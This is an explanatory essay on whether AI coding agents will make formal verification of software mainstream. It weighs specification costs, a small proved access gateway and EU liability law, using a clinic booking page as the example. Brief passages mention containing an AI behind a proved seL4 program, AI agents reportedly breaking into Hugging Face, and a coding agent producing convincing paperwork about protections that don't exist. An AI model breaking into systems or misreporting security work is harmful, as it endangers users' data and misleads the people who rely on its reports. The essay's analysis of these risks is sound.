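Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that formal verification would become common, because agents would make proofs easy to produce and people would want them when reading all the AI-written code by hand is impractical. He would like to state the properties he wants, "vibe code" the program along with its proof, and never look at the code. He expected the last obstacle to be cultural, since engineers would have to realize that the method had become practical.

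The large proofs of 2026 support the first half of Kleppmann's prediction, but the second half has less support so far. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods* observes that most people who make high-assurance software, such as that for medical devices and aircraft, don't use formal methods either. Those makers have strong reasons to avoid failures. If they start using proofs routinely as the price falls, Kleppmann will have been right that cost was the main obstacle. If they don't, specification or habit was probably the larger one.

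Chlipala, one of Fiat's creators, argues in *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* that the regular regeneration he predicts can't work if people have to check each new version, so specifications can no longer be written in natural language. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* suggests that a company test whether a specification is precise enough by imagining that its biggest competitor gets to write any program that meets the specification.

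The test is demanding. Chlipala discusses a popular style of requirement in which capitalised keywords have exact meanings and the rest is ordinary English. In his example, a vending machine must dispense a product if it is in stock and a customer presses the button and inserts payment equal to the price. A hostile competitor could build a machine that keeps the money of anyone who inserts too much, since the rule covers only exact payment. The competitor could also make the booking page obey every access rule but take a minute to respond to each click. Chlipala therefore wants specifications to cover speed as well.

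His argument depends on how often people regenerate programs. Suppose a formal specification costs $16,000 and that, without one, a person spends a day ($800) checking each new version. The specification then pays for itself after 20 versions, leaving aside the agents' costs. That takes less than two years if the clinic regenerates the page every month, but ten years if it does so twice a year.

Regenerating the software can also change behaviour that users rely on but nobody promised, such as the order in which the page lists patients. Chlipala replies that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help to avoid them. If the user is another program, a tool could check the new version against that program's code. He acknowledges that the problem needs more research for human users.

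Brooker, who works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, defends natural language in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*. He argues that almost all programs start from natural-language specifications and always have. For example, a customer asks for a daily average, and the programmer asks whether they want the mean or the median. Brooker thinks people develop a specification through such rounds of conversation, and that critics are wrong to picture a single step from a messy request to a perfect program and count every further round as a failure.

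Brooker acknowledges that ambiguity causes errors. He cites a common bug in programs for Paxos, a method by which several computers agree on a value. The bug comes from an ambiguous prose description. Where exact answers matter, he expects people to go back to formal languages, or to have a tool restate their policy formally and ask them to confirm it. He also admits that it may not be obvious when an answer is wrong and needs another round.

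That admission matters for the booking page. Brooker appeals to a history in which programmers asked questions, but the agents in the studies by Fang and colleagues asked about only a minority of the missing details. A conversation corrects only the mistakes somebody notices, so it is much better at fixing the page's layout than at fixing who can read its database. His claim that the results of most programs don't matter much may be true if every program counts equally, but a clinic's small page can still hold thousands of medical complaints.

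Brooker and Chlipala disagree less than their slogans suggest. Chlipala would let an assistant draft a specification from a conversation in English, as long as people review and keep the unambiguous version. He also accepts that when little is at stake, it may make sense to let an occasional bad program through. They disagree mainly about what people should save after the conversation. If people save only prose, someone has to check the interpretation every time an agent rebuilds the program, whereas if they save formal rules, someone has to check it only once and again whenever the rules change.

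### Business software that keeps changing

Many programmers think formal verification has little to do with their work. In a December 2025 Hacker News discussion of Kleppmann's prediction (evakhoury, 2025, *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*), QuadrupleA listed the problems that fill a programmer's ordinary day: confusing screens, outside services that change, updates that break things, and customers who aren't clear about what they want. Some faults also arise between the browser, the network, the database and the user, which the formal language may not cover. QuadrupleA thought proofs were fine for purely mathematical tasks.

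A proof would help with hardly any of the problems on that list. If the clinic changes its cancellation policy every few months, a proof that the software follows the old policy is of no use, and updating the specification costs money each time. Such applications may not even have many interesting rules, since they mostly store what people type and show it later.

But a program can have a few stable rules while most of its behaviour changes. The clinic may redesign its page every month and still never want strangers to read medical complaints. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, an essay on AI and software development, sorts requirements by how much human effort they take. Nearly everyone wants a program not to crash or let intruders tamper with it, so the essay estimates that specifying this takes almost no human effort. Replacing an existing system takes a little more, and new functions take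 the most, because people have to explore and choose among options.

The essay counts compliance with privacy laws among the things everyone wants. That seems to underestimate the effort involved. Even if everyone wants the page to obey the law, somebody still has to work out which of the clinic's staff need to see which record. The lowest category best fits faults such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

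### A small proved part beneath an unproved application

The clinic could write a precise specification for only the part that protects its data. Suppose a 200-line gateway between the page and the database controls who may read or change each record. At $12 to $23 a line, a proof of the gateway would cost between $2,300 and $4,600. If writing the specification took five days and cost $4,000, the total would be $6,300 to $8,600. An agent could then rebuild the other 1,800 lines every week without anyone redoing the proof.

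This works only under certain conditions:

1. Every request for patient data has to pass through the gateway. A forgotten backup on a public server would make the proof worthless.
2. The gateway has to establish for itself who is asking. If it accepts the page's word that a visitor is Dr Lee, a flaw in the page is enough to defeat it.
3. Authorised data can still escape later. The gateway might correctly give a patient's complaint to the part of the page that sends confirmations, which then emails it to the wrong address.

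seL4 supports a similar design for whole computers. A program running on it can reach another program or a device only if it holds a *capability*, a permission that it can't forge. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* proposes using such foundations to contain AI itself. An unproved AI system could search a store of sensitive records for signs of a threat, but could report what it found only through a small, proved program that enforces privacy rules. As the essay notes, the guarantees require someone to configure seL4 correctly, and they don't cover secrets that leak through the timing of the processor.

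Chlipala suggests spreading the cost across many projects. Most of any application resembles parts of other applications, so projects could share carefully checked components, and an agent would refer to them by name instead of writing new versions. If a general access-control component cost $500,000 to specify and prove correct, and 10,000 applications used it, each one's share would be $50.

However, sharing components alone would not have prevented the leaks at Moltbook and on the Lovable sites, which already used a database that could enforce access rules. Moltbook had no rules, so proving the database correct would not have stopped its leak. To prevent such leaks, a shared component would need to refuse all access by default, so that the site visibly fails until somebody writes the rules.

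### Who bears the loss

The calculations so far combined the clinic's losses with the patients', but the clinic decides what to spend. Economists call harm that falls on other people a negative *externality*. Kleppmann describes bugs in these terms, because most of the harm they cause falls on users. A clinic that skips the specification saves the $16,000, while a patient whose complaint leaks may lose a job or a friendship.

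Suppose the clinic bears 20% of the cost of a leak. The first row below uses the original 5% annual chance of a leak. The second uses 15%, for a case where attacks have become more common.

| Chance of a leak each year | Loss a proof avoids over five years | The clinic's 20% of that |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $45,000 | $9,000 |
| 15% | $135,000 | $27,000 |

Proving the whole page costs between $39,000 and $62,000. In the second row, the proof is clearly worthwhile for the clinic and patients together, but the clinic would lose money by paying for it. If the small gateway prevented the same leaks, even the $9,000 in the first row would cover its cost.

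Competition doesn't reliably correct this. Kemper, a lawyer, points out that customers can't fully judge how secure a product is and often care more about other features. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars with hidden faults. If buyers can't tell a secure page from an insecure one, they won't pay more for the secure one, so careful makers can't recover what they spend on security.

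AI can make leaks more likely by making flaws cheaper to find. Many small sites have been fairly safe because they weren't worth an attacker's time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skilled person needs two days, or $1,600, to break into a clinic's page and can expect to sell the records for $500. The attack would lose money. If an agent could do it for $20, every such page would become worth attacking. Coding agents have already done most of the searching that uncovered 1,186 flaws in 200 live applications. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in the summer of 2026.

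Defenders can use the same agents to search for flaws before the page goes online. *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* also argues against pessimism about AI and security flaws. If people can regenerate a program cheaply, they can rebuild everything when researchers discover a new kind of attack. That would help an organisation with precise specifications and somebody to act on the discovery. But the clinic manager may never run an audit, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the clinic hasn't repaired.

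### What European law makes the maker pay for

A law can make the clinic or a software company bear more of the loss. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers software and applies to products that makers put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, including safety-related cybersecurity.

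EU countries have to write the Directive into their own law. Germany's parliament passed the necessary law in October 2026, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a manufacturer to include anyone who develops a product for their own use or has someone else design it. A clinic that gets a booking page from an agent and uses it in its business would probably count as the manufacturer. The Directive's preamble extends this to publicly funded services. It also treats software as a product even if people only use it online, but excludes "the mere source code of software", which it regards as information.

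Only certain kinds of damage count.

| What goes wrong | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The page silently cancels an urgent appointment, and the delay injures the patient | Probably, if the patient can establish the defect and the link to the injury |
| An app destroys a patient's private health diary | Yes, for the resulting financial loss, but there may be none if a free backup exists |
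| A stranger reads a patient's complaint | Not for the loss of privacy alone |
| The clinic loses a week of its own bookings | No, because the clinic isn't a natural person and used the data professionally |

This kind of software seems most prone to the failure in the third row. The Directive's preamble distinguishes leaks from the destruction of data, and leaves compensation for leaks to data-protection law. A patient might still have a claim under the Directive if a leak caused medically recognised psychological harm, which it counts as personal injury.

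For damage the Directive covers, several provisions weaken software companies' usual defences. Kemper notes that many have avoided liability by limiting their warranties, but under the Directive a contract can't limit or exclude liability to the injured person. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect once the victim shows that it is likely, though the maker can try to rebut the presumption. A maker can also avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That test is objective, so a maker couldn't meet it by saying that nobody had read the code. If a cheap AI audit would have found the defect, this defence will probably fail.

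The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) instead sets duties before anything goes wrong. Makers of products with digital elements, which include software, must assess the security risks, design the product accordingly and document the assessment. They must also deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. These main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*.

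According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the duty to report problems has been in force since 11 September 2026. A maker who learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *CRA reporting obligations* that the duty also covers older products, but that it depends on what the maker knows, and that makers don't have to search all their old products for flaws. A maker who doesn't check its older products may therefore have nothing to report about them.

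The Act would probably not apply to the clinic's page. It covers products that businesses supply to others, and its preamble excludes websites that don't support such a product. For software it does cover, Kemper warns that a coding agent could also write the required risk assessment and produce convincing paperwork about protections that don't exist. She writes that the United States has no general law setting cybersecurity requirements for products, so buyers there rely on industry-specific rules, contracts and lawsuits.

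Politicians still disagree about whether the company behind an AI model should also pay. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc reports that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

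There is a reasonable economic case for making the model's developer share the cost of faulty programs. A small clinic may be unable to compensate thousands of patients, and the developer could prevent the same mistake in many programs by changing its agent's defaults. But the developer can't know which staff a clinic trusts with a record. If it had to pay whenever its agent guessed wrong, it would probably make the agent ask more questions, or refuse to build the page until the manager had answered them.
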